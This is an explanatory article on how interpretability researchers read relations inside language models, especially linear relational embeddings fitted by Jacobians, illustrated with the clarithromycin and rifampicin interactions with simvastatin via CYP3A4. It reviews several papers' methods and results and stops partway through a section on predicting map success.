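# Reading Relations Inside Language Models: Linear Relational Embeddings, Function Vectors and Task Vectors

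## When a reasoning step is a relation and not a thing

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. When it works through a question in steps, some steps are things, such as an enzyme or a country. Others are relations between things or operations on them, such as a drug inhibiting an enzyme, a city being the capital of a country, or a word turning into its opposite. Interpretability researchers, who study what a model computes between its input and its output, have three main tools for relations and operations. A linear relational embedding is a matrix together with a constant vector, while function vectors and task vectors are single vectors. Each tool lets a researcher handle a relation or operation, which English expresses with a verb, as a mathematical object.

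The hope is that these objects could serve as evidence of how a model reached an answer. A doctor who gets a correct answer may still want to know whether the model worked through the pharmacology or recalled a similar sentence, and a lawyer may want to know whether it applied the legal standard. In both fields, the step that needs checking is often a relation.

### Two drugs and one enzyme

Simvastatin lowers cholesterol, and the body breaks it down with an enzyme called CYP3A4. The antibiotic clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4, so simvastatin builds up in the blood of a patient who takes both drugs. *ZOCOR (simvastatin) tablets, for oral use*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) label for a branded version, warns that strong CYP3A4 inhibitors raise the risk of myopathy (muscle pain or weakness with blood levels of a muscle enzyme more than ten times the normal limit) and of rhabdomyolysis,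 a more severe form that can injure the kidneys and is occasionally fatal. The risk rises considerably with exposure to simvastatin. In the trials that the label cites, myopathy occurred in about 0.03% of patients on 20 mg a day and 0.61% of patients on 80 mg. The label contraindicates simvastatin with strong CYP3A4 inhibitors, meaning that doctors should not prescribe them together, and lists clarithromycin as an example. The FDA's label for clarithromycin also contraindicates the combination.

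Rifampicin, a tuberculosis drug that Americans call rifampin, has the opposite effect on the same enzyme. It induces CYP3A4, so the body has more of the enzyme and clears simvastatin faster. The *Summary of Product Characteristics* (2025) for a simvastatin tablet, from Ireland's Health Products Regulatory Authority (HPRA), covers both interactions. It contraindicates clarithromycin with simvastatin. For rifampicin, it reports a study in healthy volunteers in which total exposure to simvastatin acid, the active form of the drug, fell by 93%, and it warns that patients on long-term rifampicin may lose the benefit of the statin. The FDA's label *Rifampin Capsules, USP*, revised in August 2026, also lists simvastatin among the drugs whose exposure falls, but does not forbid the combination.

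It helps to write the facts as triples of subject, relation and object, an old notation in artificial intelligence that Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, also use for the facts inside language models:

- (clarithromycin, inhibits, CYP3A4) and (CYP3A4, breaks down, simvastatin), so simvastatin levels rise.
- (rifampicin, induces, CYP3A4) and (CYP3A4, breaks down, simvastatin), so simvastatin levels fall.

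CYP3A4 is the bridge entity in both chains, the named thing that links one fact to the next. "Inhibits" and "induces" are relation-type intermediates, which are steps that consist of a relation.

Now suppose that a model answers correctly in both cases, and that a researcher finds CYP3A4 represented inside it each time (interpretability researchers have had some success at finding such bridge entities). The finding would be useful, since it would suggest that the model had identified the enzyme. But because the measurement is the same for clarithromycin and rifampicin, nothing computed from it can distinguish the two drugs, and it leaves out the whole clinical difference between them.

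Searching for the verb "inhibits" as well does not help much, because simvastatin and rifampicin both inhibit enzymes other than CYP3A4. According to the FDA, simvastatin's active form inhibits HMG-CoA reductase, an enzyme the body needs to make cholesterol, and rifampicin works against tuberculosis by inhibiting the bacteria's RNA polymerase. Rifampicin does not inhibit CYP3A4, and neither does simvastatin, as the HPRA notes. But a model with flawless pharmacology could still have both "CYP3A4" and "inhibits" active in the rifampicin case. The researcher therefore needs to find the relation attached to the right subject and the right object.

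The pharmacology has further complications, which are useful because each shows a way a test can go wrong. The table below compares clarithromycin and rifampicin with three other drugs that people may take with simvastatin. The changes in exposure come from the HPRA and the limit on diltiazem from the FDA.

| Drug taken with simvastatin | Relation to CYP3A4 | Exposure to simvastatin or its active form | Instruction |
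|---|---|---|---|
| Clarithromycin | inhibits strongly | up about 5-fold or more (the threshold for a strong inhibitor) | contraindicated |
| Itraconazole (antifungal) | inhibits strongly | up more than 10-fold | contraindicated |
| Diltiazem (heart drug) | inhibits moderately | up 2.7-fold | no more than 10 mg of simvastatin a day |
| Gemfibrozil (lowers blood fats) | not the suspected cause | up 1.9-fold | contraindicated |
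| Rifampicin | induces | down 93% | no contraindication, but the statin may stop working |

Diltiazem inhibits the same enzyme as clarithromycin, but more weakly, so it leads to a dose limit instead of a prohibition. The step that leads to "contraindicated" is therefore something like "inhibits strongly", not just "inhibits". Gemfibrozil leads to the same prohibition through a different mechanism, possibly involving a transport protein called OATP1B1. The verb alone also doesn't determine whether a combination is contraindicated. The FDA contraindicates rifampicin with some other drugs because induction lowers their levels. For example, praziquantel, a treatment for parasitic worms, drops so far that laboratories can no longer detect it in the blood.

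Even the clarithromycin case has a second path. Malone, Horn and colleagues note in *Atorvastatin or Lovastatin or Simvastatin + Clarithromycin*, a decision table for pharmacists, that clarithromycin also inhibits OATP1B1, which helps carry statins into the liver. The chain through CYP3A4 is correct, but a model could reason soundly about this pair of drugs and attribute part of the interaction to OATP1B1.

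### What there is to look at inside a model

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a fragment of one. A long name such as "clarithromycin" is usually split into several tokens. So is "CYP3A4", which may well share its first token with related enzymes such as CYP2C9. In that case, a researcher who reads just the first token can identify only the enzyme family.

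For every token the model holds a vector, a list of numbers that is typically thousands of entries long. The vector passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer adds something to it. The vector for one token after a given layer is a hidden state. If h is the hidden state that enters a layer, the state that leaves it is roughly

h + a + m,

where a comes from the layer's attention heads and m from a second component called a multi-layer perceptron. Attention heads are the parts that move information between tokens. Each head computes how much to draw from each of the earlier tokens and copies a transformed version of what it finds there, so it is through attention that the last word of a question comes to reflect the drug named at its start. The multi-layer perceptron works on one token at a time.

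Hernandez and colleagues summarise earlier work that treats the perceptrons as a store of facts. On this account, as the name "Miles Davis" passes through the layers, the hidden state at its last token accumulates facts about him, such as that he played the trumpet and was born in Alton, Illinois. A later stage of the computation then selects the fact needed to complete the sentence. With "clarithromycin", one would expect the hidden state to accumulate facts about antibiotics and, if the model has learned it, something about CYP3A4.

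A language model's final output layer takes the last token's final hidden state and gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The token with the highest score is the model's top prediction. The logit lens, introduced in 2020 by a writer under the name nostalgebraist, applies the same output layer to hidden states from earlier layers to show which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. The method takes little compute and is often revealing, but it translates every hidden state into candidates for the next token. A bridge entity can show up as a word because it has a name. A relation might show up as "inhibits", or it might affect the computation without making any particular word more likely.

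Probes do not have this restriction. A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states to predict some property. To look for our relation, a researcher could collect hidden states for many drugs, label each drug an inhibitor or an inducer of CYP3A4, and fit a vector w and a constant c so that w·h + c is positive for inhibitors and negative for inducers. If the probe then classifies new drugs correctly, the information is in the hidden states in some form, but not necessarily the form the researcher had in mind. The strong inhibitors that the FDA lists include itraconazole, ketoconazole, posaconazole, voriconazole, erythromycin and clarithromycin. A probe that had learned only drug-name endings such as "-conazole" and "-thromycin" would classify many of the drugs on that list correctly.

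In activation patching, the researcher intervenes in the model's computation. The researcher runs the model on the question about clarithromycin, runs it again on the same question about rifampicin, and then repeats the first run with one hidden state replaced by its counterpart from the second. If the answer changes from "do not combine" to "the statin may stop working", the state taken from the second run had some influence on the answer. In practice, researchers usually measure how much the probability of each answer shifts, because checking only whether the answer changes is a crude measure.

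In this example, replacing the hidden state at the drug's name changes the relation, but it also changes the drug and everything else the model has stored about it. One control is to patch in the state for itraconazole, which changes the drug but keeps the relation. A model that works through the relation should then give the same answer. Diltiazem would be a harder control, because the answer should then weaken to a dose limit.

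So far, the question has named the drugs and the model has had to supply the relation. Researchers also rely heavily on in-context learning to make a model apply a relation without naming it. The model performs a task that it knows only from examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a capable model continues with "late". The prompt contains no instruction to find opposites, so something in the hidden states has to determine which operation the model performs on the last word.

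### Three questions about a relation step

A model tells a doctor not to combine clarithromycin and simvastatin, and someone claims it gave this advice because clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4. Checking that claim against the model's internals requires answering three separate questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

1. Is the relation represented? Something in the hidden states has to differ according to whether clarithromycin inhibits the enzyme or not. A successful probe is evidence of this kind.

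2. Is it the relation claimed, and not a similar one? The candidates that a test has to rule out are close by: "induces", "is broken down by", "inhibits weakly", and the vaguer "interacts with", which is true of clarithromycin and rifampicin alike. A test that compares drugs that inhibit CYP3A4 with drugs that leave it alone cannot exclude "interacts with". For that, the inducers have to be among the comparisons.

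3. Does the answer depend on it? Regulators print the forbidden pair in so many words, and a model that has read enough labels can store (clarithromycin, is contraindicated with, simvastatin) as a fact in its own right. It may also have stored that clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4, in a form that a probe picks up easily, and make no use of it here.

The last possibility matters for new drugs, even though the answer here is right either way. A model that works through the relation can handle a medicine that came to market last month, provided the prompt describes it as a strong CYP3A4 inhibitor. A model that recalls forbidden pairs can't, because it hasn't learned any that include the new drug.

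Dependence is also hard to test, as much because of the pharmacology as because of the model. If a researcher erases "inhibits CYP3A4" from the hidden states and the output is still not to combine the drugs, the model may have memorised the pair. It may also have used the transporter that Malone and Horn's group describe, in which case its reasoning was sound and it had two valid routes to the answer. If a patch does flip the answer, it may have carried over general information that the drug is dangerous, in which case the answer depends on that information and not on the claimed relation.

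### A relation as a map, a relation as a trigger

Before we can ask these questions about a relation, we need a way to describe it in terms of the model's internals. One way is to treat it as a map from subject to object. Hernandez and colleagues look for a function R that maps the vector for the subject s to approximately the vector for the object o whenever (s, r, o) is a fact. In the simplest useful version, R(s) = Ws + b, where the matrix W and the vector b are specific to the relation and the same for every subject. A single map for "inhibits" would therefore have to send clarithromycin to CYP3A4 and simvastatin acid to HMG-CoA reductase.

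The other way is to treat the relation as an operation that a vector can trigger. A researcher takes a vector v from runs in which the model performs a task, such as finding opposites from examples, and inserts it into the model's hidden states while the model reads a prompt with a new word and no examples. The researcher either adds v to a hidden state h (h becomes h + v) or replaces h with v. If the model then performs the task on the new word, v has triggered the operation, but the model still computes the opposite itself.

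## Linear relational embeddings: a relation as a map from subject to object

The idea of a relation as a map is older than today's language models. In the technical report *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) represented each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix. To answer a question such as "who is Colin's aunt?", they multiplied Colin's vector by the matrix for "aunt" and chose the concept whose vector was closest to the result. Later work usually cites the journal version, Paccanaro and Hinton (2001).

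Their program took only triples as input, not text, and fitted vectors and matrices to them. The simplest set of triples covered arithmetic on the digits 0 to 9, wrapping round after 9 so that 9 + 3 = 2. With nine operations, from −4 to +4, there are 90 triples. One can solve this by hand in two dimensions by spacing the digits evenly around a circle and making each operation a rotation. "+3" is then a turn of 108 degrees, which takes 4 (at 144 degrees) to 7 (at 252 degrees). After training on 70 of the triples, the program found an equivalent solution, with the digits in a different order around the circle, and completed all 90 correctly.

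The obvious way to train such a system is to minimise the distance between the product Ra (the relation's matrix times the first concept's vector) and the correct answer b. Unfortunately, shrinking every vector to zero also makes that distance zero. Paccanaro and Hinton instead maximised, for each triple, the logarithm of

exp(−‖Ra − b‖²) / Σ exp(−‖Ra − v‖²),

where the sum runs over the vectors v of all the concepts. The fraction is close to 1 only if Ra lies near b and well away from everything else.

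A harder task used two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people, 12 relations and 112 triples. Using three-dimensional vectors, the program made no errors even when Paccanaro and Hinton held back 12 triples during training. In one test they withheld both triples about Colin's aunts, Jennifer and Margaret, and the program still found the two women. It had to infer the answer from the other triples, which determine both the matrix for "aunt" and the positions of the three people in the tree.

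They also tested the method on the real family tree of one of the two researchers, with 49 people and 644 triples. Most of the errors on triples held back from training arose because the matrix for "brother of" behaved like "son of the parents of", which makes a man his own brother. So a matrix can give the right answer to nearly every question and still represent a slightly different relation from the one it was labeled with.

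### Getting the map from a trained model

Hernandez and colleagues instead studied existing language models that had not been trained to relate subjects and objects by matrices, mainly GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters. Such a model has a vector for Miles Davis and, after dozens of layers of nonlinear computation, produces a vector for whatever comes after "Miles Davis plays the". Hernandez and colleagues asked whether, for a fixed relation, a single matrix and a constant could replace all of that computation.

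Let s be the hidden state at the last token of the subject after some middle layer. Let o be the final-layer hidden state from which the model predicts the first token of the object. The model computes o from s and the surrounding text c, so we write o = F(s, c), where F is all the computation in between.

Near any particular subject s₀, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates F by a straight-line function:

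F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + J(s − s₀).

J is the Jacobian of F at s₀. Each of its entries gives the rate at which one coordinate of o changes as one coordinate of s changes. Multiplying out gives

F(s, c) ≈ Js + [F(s₀, c) − Js₀].

The bracket doesn't contain s, so it is a constant vector. One example therefore already yields a complete affine map, which should be accurate for subjects close to s₀. To get a map that works across the relation, Hernandez and colleagues computed J and the bracket for eight subjects and averaged them:

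W = average of Jᵢ,  b = average of F(sᵢ, cᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ.

Each prompt first listed the other seven subjects with their objects, which made GPT-J more likely to continue with the intended kind of object. The averaging assumes that the model's departures from a straight line cancel out across subjects, in both value and slope.

The last ingredient is a scale factor. Transformers apply layer normalization, which rescales a hidden state to a standard size before the next component reads it. This happens to s on its way into the later layers and to o before the output layer. Changes in the size of s therefore do not carry through to the size of o, and a Jacobian can get the direction of a change right and its magnitude wrong. In practice the magnitude came out too small. Hernandez and colleagues moved in a straight line from one subject's vector to another's and compared the true change in output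 with the change that W predicts. For the four relations they report, the true change was between 2.5 and 4.3 times as large. They corrected for this by multiplying W, but not b, by a constant β:

LRE(s) = βWs + b.

They set β once for each model, at 2.25 for GPT-J. This correction raised the map's agreement with GPT-J, averaged over relations, from 43% of subjects with β = 1 to 59%.

### A two-dimensional example

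Suppose that hidden states have two coordinates instead of thousands, that there are two reference subjects instead of eight, and that β = 1. The researcher runs the model on both subjects and records the following:

| Reference subject s | Output F(s) | Jacobian J | F(s) − Js |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | diag(1, 2) | (2, 1) − (1, 0) = (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 3) | diag(3, 2) | (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1) |

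Here diag(1, 2) is the matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 2. Averaging gives W = diag(2, 2) and b = (1, 1). For a new subject (0.5, 1), the map predicts

W(0.5, 1) + b = (1, 2) + (1, 1) = (2, 3).

The averaged map may be inexact even for the subjects used to compute it. It sends (1, 0) to (3, 1), although the model's output there was (2, 1), because the two Jacobians differ in the first coordinate and W is their average.

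We can also invert the map to find the subject that gives a chosen output. Say we want the output for our new subject to be (4, 3) instead of (2, 3), a change of (2, 0). The inverse of W halves each coordinate, so we add (1, 0) to the subject. The edited subject is (1.5, 1), and the map sends it to (3, 2) + (1, 1) = (4, 3).

Inverting W takes more care in a real model. If W were diag(2, 0.01), moving the second output coordinate by 0.1 would require moving the subject by 10, far from anything the model normally processes. A matrix with thousands of dimensions has many such weak directions, and they dominate a full inverse. Hernandez and colleagues therefore used a low-rank pseudoinverse, W†, which inverts W along its strongest directions and discards the rest. They kept between 17 and 243 directions, depending on the relation.

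### How often the map agrees with the model

Hernandez and colleagues collected 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts. The relations were factual (a company's CEO), commonsense (the colour of a fruit), linguistic (the past tense of a verb) or stereotyped (the gender associated with an occupation). They discarded every fact that GPT-J got wrong, which removed about half of the factual ones. For each relation, they fitted the map to eight subjects, applied it to the others, passed the result through GPT-J's output layer, and checked whether the top token matched the model's own prediction. They repeated this 24 times with different sets of eight subjects.

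They describe the maps as robust for 48% of the relations. This corresponds to the 22 of 46 relations listed in their results that have a faithfulness above 60%; 31 are above 50%. A few of the GPT-J results show the spread. The last column gives the share of edits that succeeded in a test described below.

| Relation | Different objects in the data | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
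| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Athlete to sport | 5 | 76% | 94% |
| City to country | 21 | 44% | 89% |
| Star to constellation | 31 | 41% | 27% |
| Task to tool | 51 | 29% | 76% |
| Person to father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company to CEO | 287 | 6% | 31% |

GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried agreed with it on more than 6% of them at any layer, so the model evidently gets to those answers in some other way. Hernandez and colleagues note that the worst relations have people or companies as objects, and suggest that these sets of possible objects may be too large for the model to encode linearly at a single layer. Size can't be the whole explanation, because superlatives have 79 different objects and reach 93% agreement, while "product made by company" has 30 and reaches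 31%. Some maps may also do well because they extract a coarse property of the subject, such as an associated country, as Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*.

Hernandez and colleagues tested four alternatives, and all did worse. The first was the logit lens, which uses no map. The second added a constant vector to s, and the third fitted a matrix by ordinary linear regression on the same eight examples. The fourth applied the Jacobian method to the subject's initial embedding, before any layer had added facts to it. Regression is at a particular disadvantage because eight pairs of vectors leave a matrix with millions of entries almost entirely undetermined, whereas a Jacobian gives a value for every entry from a single example.

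The constant b can account for some of a map's faithfulness by itself. With β = 0, the subject drops out of the formula and the map gives the same answer for every subject, yet its faithfulness still averaged 17%. A researcher who fitted a map for "inhibits" to the FDA's list of strong CYP3A4 inhibitors could get perfect agreement from b alone, because the correct object is CYP3A4 every time. To test whether the map uses the subject, the examples would have to include drugs that inhibit other enzymes.

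The scoring would also have to change. Hernandez and colleagues checked only the first token of each object. In "person attended university", the first token identifies only 37 of 69 universities, because many names begin with "University of". A map for enzymes could likewise predict the wrong member of a family and still count as faithful. The data also list only one object per subject, but clarithromycin inhibits both an enzyme and a transporter.

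### Editing the subject to change the answer

A map can reproduce a model's answers without resembling the computation behind them. To test for a causal role, Hernandez and colleagues used the inverted map to edit the subject. GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet" and gives "guitar" for Cat Stevens. They took the two output states, o for Davis and o′ for Stevens, computed

Δs = W†(o′ − o),

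and added Δs to the hidden state for Miles Davis at one layer. The edit succeeded if "guitar" became the model's top prediction. In this case GPT-J went on to write that Davis plays the "guitar live with his band".

To set an upper limit for their edits, they replaced Davis's hidden state with Stevens's. They also tried inserting a vector for the answer "guitar", to check that their edit did more than write the answer into the prompt. For the relations they plot layer by layer, the map's edits did about as well as the replacement and behaved differently from the inserted answers. Averaged over all relations, the map's edits succeeded 81% of the time.

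The edit is also, in principle, more targeted than replacing the whole hidden state, because Δs lies only along the directions that the map for this relation uses most. Hernandez and colleagues read some of the edited continuations and found them fluent, but they did not measure whether the edit left other facts unchanged, for example whether the model would still say that Miles Davis came from Alton, Illinois. A researcher who wanted to change only "inhibits" to "induces" would need that measurement.

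Edits also tended to work for relations with faithful maps, with a correlation of R = 0.84 in GPT-J. This figure is somewhat inflated because Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and rank for each relation to make the edits as successful as possible, and chose β to make the two scores agree as well as possible. When they chose layer and rank for faithfulness instead, the correlation was 0.74. With the original layers and ranks but β = 1, it was 0.58.

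Some relations depart from the trend. For "city to country", the map predicts the model's answer for 44% of cities, but edits succeed 89% of the time. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that an approximation can be good enough for editing even when it fails to capture the full computation. A successful edit shows that a direction in the hidden state influences the answer, but not that the model normally computes the country using anything like this matrix.

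### What the layers show, and a fact the model does not output

How well the map works depends heavily on the layer. For "plays the sport of", it works on hidden states from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J, and then its faithfulness drops sharply. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that a hidden state both stores information about the current word and helps predict the next one, and that in later layers the second use displaces the first. They tested this with prompts that leave out the relation, such as "LeBron James basketball Roger Federer tennis Lionel Messi", where the sport comes directly after the name. In these prompts, predicting the next word requires the information about the sport, and faithfulness kept improving in the later layers. A relation that can't be found at a late layer may therefore still be readable at an earlier one.

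Edits stop working at an even earlier layer than the map does, probably because of attention. By the time a researcher edits the subject at layer 15, later tokens have already received information from the unedited subject at layers 1 to 14, and that information still reaches the output.

Hernandez and colleagues also used the map to read attributes from hidden states, with a method called the attribute lens. It works like the logit lens, except that it applies the map for a chosen relation to a hidden state before the output layer. On the prompt "Bill Bradley was a", a lens for sports gives "basketball" and a lens for universities gives "Princeton", both correct for the former senator.

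Their main test used prompts designed to make the model state a falsehood. One type states a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then begins the sentence a third time. The other states the falsehood once and then instructs the model to repeat it exactly. Each type had 11,891 prompts, all about facts that GPT-J gets right without the misleading text. The table gives the share of prompts on which the true object ranked first, or among the first three.

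| Type of prompt | Model's output: first | Lens: first | Model's output: top three | Lens: top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood repeated | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Instruction to repeat | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

The model's output scores are low by design. The lens scores show that the lens can often still recover London from the hidden state at "England" when the model is about to print Oslo. This makes the lens useful for discovering what a model has stored, but limits what it can establish about reasoning, because here it recovers a fact that the model's answer does not reflect.

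### From a map to a classifier

Researchers often want to know only whether a hidden state represents a drug as an inhibitor of CYP3A4, rather than what the drug inhibits in general. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, built a classifier for such questions by running the map backwards. Their "linear relational concept" is a relation with its object filled in, such as "located in the country of France". To get the concept's direction, they take the hidden states for the object, subtract b, multiply by W†, average the results and scale the average to length 1. They leave out β because the scaling would cancel it. To classify a city, they compute the dot product of its hidden state with each country's direction and choose the country with the largest result.

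They also averaged over all the tokens of the object, which removes the reliance on first tokens, and read the object at a middle layer instead of the last. On the relations that Hernandez and colleagues had collected, excluding those, such as capitals, where each object has only one subject, the classifier was right 81% of the time in Llama2-7b. A support vector machine, a standard linear probe trained on the same data, was right 73% of the time. Adding and subtracting the directions at every layer made the new object more probable than the old one in 78% of cases, compared with 69% for the probe's directions. In GPT-J, the method still had an advantage in editing, but its advantage in accuracy was not statistically significant.

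Chanin and colleagues got 31% accuracy when they fitted the map to a single example with the same object as the concept, such as a French city for "located in France", and 69% when the example had a different object. This difference remains unexplained. For "inhibits CYP3A4", it would be another reason to include drugs that act on other enzymes.

They also describe how a model can answer correctly without having stored the fact. GPT-J names Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person with the surname Eastwood. It gets some real Eastwoods right in the same way, so a method that treats every correct answer as evidence of a stored relation will mistake these guesses for knowledge.

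### Where the matrix is enough

Paccanaro and Hinton used a matrix with no constant, while Hernandez and colleagues needed a constant as well. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, asked when the constant is necessary. They compared the full map, βWs + b, with Ws alone on word pairs covering forty relations.

For 14 relations of morphology, the way words change form, the matrix alone agreed with GPT-J on 90% of cases and the full map on 95%. For the other relations, which concern meaning and encyclopedic facts, the figures were 40% and 61%. Llama-7b gave similar results. In tests on other languages, the contrast was clearest for the relation between a thing and its colour, where the matrix alone scored 19%, the full map scored 70%, and just adding b to the subject's hidden state scored 45%.

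Turning "walk" into "walked" and finding the colour of a banana both fit the formula but rely on different parts of it. The constant is the same for every subject, and it plausibly shifts the output towards colour words in general while the matrix determines which colour. "Inhibits" is a relation of meaning, so the strong results on morphology are a poor guide to how well a map for it would work. Xia and Kalita did not run an edit test either, so their figures measure agreement with the model, not causal influence.

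### Tests on newer models

Besides GPT-J, which is now a historical model, Hernandez and colleagues tested GPT-2-XL, which is older, and LLaMA-13B, from 2023. Faithfulness and edit success correlated about as strongly in both as in GPT-J (0.85 and 0.83). The models differed more in which relations are linear. The ranking of relations in GPT-J correlated at 0.85 with the ranking in GPT-2-XL and at 0.71 with the one in LLaMA-13B, but the rankings in those two models correlated with each other at only 0.58. A relation with a good map in one model may therefore not have one in another.

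Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, tested Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B with whole sentences as subjects. The relations were the sentence's language, its tense, whether it states a fact or an opinion, and whether it is true. They compared the Jacobian method, fitted to five examples, with a linear probe trained on thousands of sentences to match the model's own probabilities for each answer.

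The Jacobian method came close to the probe only for truthfulness. In some of the other cases, it gave the same answer for almost every input. In Gemma, for example, it gave "Arabic" or "Swahili" as the language of almost any sentence. The probe matched the models' answers on tense and truthfulness with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of about 0.9 or higher. For language, it scored 0.98 in Llama and 0.62 in Gemma.

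The comparison is imperfect because the probe had far more data, the two methods used different prompts, and a sentence's tense is a different kind of thing from a company's CEO. But the probe's success shows that the information was linearly readable in several cases where the Jacobian method missed it. Valer and colleagues also found the Jacobian method slow, at about 30 minutes for one relation at one layer, and sensitive to the choice of β. When this method finds no map for a relation in a newer model, the relation may still be linear, and the estimate of the matrix may be bad.

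## Whether these maps capture the relation or a property of the subject

Suppose a linear relational embedding fitted to the relation "landmark is in country" maps the Eiffel Tower to France and the Taj Mahal to India. One explanation is that the map encodes the relation between a landmark and the country where it stands. We can call this the relation reading. The other explanation, the property reading, is that the hidden state for "Eiffel Tower" already carries a broad association with France, and the map extracts that country.

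The two readings predict different results when a map is applied to subjects of another relation. If the landmark-to-country map captures the relation, we would not expect it to work on foods, because standing in a country and coming from its cuisine are different relations. If it captures a property of the subject, it should send "croissant" to France as readily as it does "Eiffel Tower". Hernandez and colleagues scored each map only on subjects of its own relation, where both readings predict success.

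This difference matters for our two drugs. A map that picks out the enzyme people associate with a drug would send both clarithromycin and rifampicin to CYP3A4. It would look like a good map for "inhibits" if it were tested only on inhibitors like clarithromycin, but it would give the wrong answer for rifampicin, which induces CYP3A4.

### Applying one relation's map to another relation's subjects

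Christ and colleagues tried every map on every relation's subjects, a procedure they call cross-evaluation. They obtain a decoder f_j (a matrix and a constant) for each relation j, apply it to the subjects of each relation l, and record

F(j, l) = the share of subjects of relation l for which f_j gives the right object.

The diagonal of this table holds the usual scores. Entries off the diagonal should be near zero if each map is specific to its relation. Christ and colleagues use the true objects both to train their decoders and to score them, so their "faithfulness" measures accuracy, not agreement with the model.

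Most decoders for the 47 relations that Hernandez and colleagues collected did best on their own relation, but several scored above 0.7 on a different one. Not all of these overlaps come from similar meanings. For example, the decoder for a word's first letter works on superlatives, probably because pairs like "fast" and "fastest" begin with the same token.

Christ and colleagues then built a set of 79 relations with deliberate overlaps. Three of them map an occupation, a university degree or a character trait to the gender stereotypically associated with it. Each of the three decoders scored about 0.65 on all three relations, and the occupation decoder did better on character traits than the character-trait decoder did. This result is suggestive but modest, because the only answers are "man" and "woman", and always giving the more common answer scores at least 0.5.

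The relations whose objects are countries give stronger evidence, because there are many countries to choose from. Decoders for landmarks, cities and languages worked on one another's subjects but scored zero on relations with no property in common. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B showed the same blocks as GPT-J. Christ and colleagues conclude that the decoders mostly extract a coarse property, such as country or gender, from many kinds of subject.

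The properties do not always match the categories a person would choose. The gender relations split into two blocks, one for roles such as occupations and one for the names of actors, athletes and other people. Relations that Christ and colleagues had grouped under "age", such as sheep to lamb and intern to young, had nothing in common. A map for "inhibits" therefore may not overlap with the relations a pharmacologist considers similar.

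Antonyms also form a block, and they are harder to describe as a property of the subject. Decoders for the opposites of adjectives, nouns and adverbs are largely interchangeable, but "cold" is not an attribute of "hot" in the way that France is an attribute of the Eiffel Tower. Even if the hidden state for "hot" is associated with "cold", it is presumably associated with "warm" and "weather" too, so something still has to select the opposite. These decoders seem to share a relation that applies to several parts of speech. Interchangeable maps can therefore mean that two relations depend on one property or that they are one relation under two names, and cross-evaluation alone cannot distinguish these cases.

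### Forty-seven maps in one, and relations held back from training

If the maps share structure, it should be possible to store them together in less space. Christ and colleagues trained a single network to produce all 47. Leaving out the constants, its simpler version amounts to

W_r = P(a₁T₁ + a₂T₂ + … + a_K T_K)Q.

Q reduces the subject's 4,096 coordinates to at most a few hundred, and P expands the result back to full size. The small matrices T₁ to T_K are the same for every relation. Only the weights a₁ to a_K depend on the relation, and the network computes them from an embedding, a vector that represents the relation.

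The 47 matrices contain 788 million numbers when stored separately. Maps from the Jacobian method scored an average of 0.41 against the true objects, and networks with fewer than a million parameters scored higher. In 13 of the 47 relations, the network did worse on facts held back from training than a constant guess of the most common object, so some of its success was memorisation.

Shared properties can't account for all of the compression, because the 47 relations overlap little in cross-evaluation and their maps still compress well. This makes compression weaker evidence for the property reading. A more direct test is to hold back whole relations from training and have the network produce their maps. With 20 of the 79 relations held back, the network beat the constant guess on 15 and the Jacobian method on 12. But it succeeded only where a training relation was so close that its map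 would have worked as well, so the network had found the right property and had not constructed a new relation.

The results for arithmetic were different, with Christ and colleagues training on three quarters of 50 operations such as "plus 6" and "minus 3" and averaging 0.96 on the rest. The property reading has trouble here because 13 must map to 19 under "plus 6" and to 10 under "minus 3". The hidden state for 13 may well encode its size as a property, but the map must then shift that size by the right amount, much as the rotations that represent addition do in Paccanaro and Hinton's system. When Christ and colleagues replaced the relation embeddings with random ones, performance on held-back pairs dropped drastically.

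The operations also lie along a line, and most of those held out had close neighbours in the training set, so the network could interpolate. Effects on an enzyme might have a similar order, from strong inhibition through no effect to strong induction, but Christ and colleagues did not test any relations like these.

### Predicting a map's success without the relation

If a map succeeds because the subject's state already carries the answer, a researcher should be able to predict its success without fitting it. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, tested this with an "entity lens", which adapts an earlier method called the Jacobian lens. To read the hidden state s for France, they take eight other countries, place each in the prompt "{} is known for", and compute the Jacobian Jᵢ from that country's state sᵢ to the model's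 final hidden state. The lens is

average of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ).

Passing this vector through the output layer ranks every token in the vocabulary by how much more strongly the model associates it with France than with the other countries. Rohweder and colleagues then find where the model's own answer to a relation ranks. The lens uses no prompt about capitals or currencies, so the relation only determines which answer they look up.

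They did this for 28 relations between named things in OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Linear relational embeddings gave the same answer as the model for 87.5% of countries when asked for the capital city, but for 7.5% of people when asked for the father. The answer's median rank in the lens was about 7th for capitals and about 5,000th for fathers. Across all 28 relations, the lens score and the faithfulness of the map had a rank correlation of ρ = 0.7355. The frequency of the answer tokens did not explain this correlation. No single type of subject explained it either, since it stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when they left out each type in turn.

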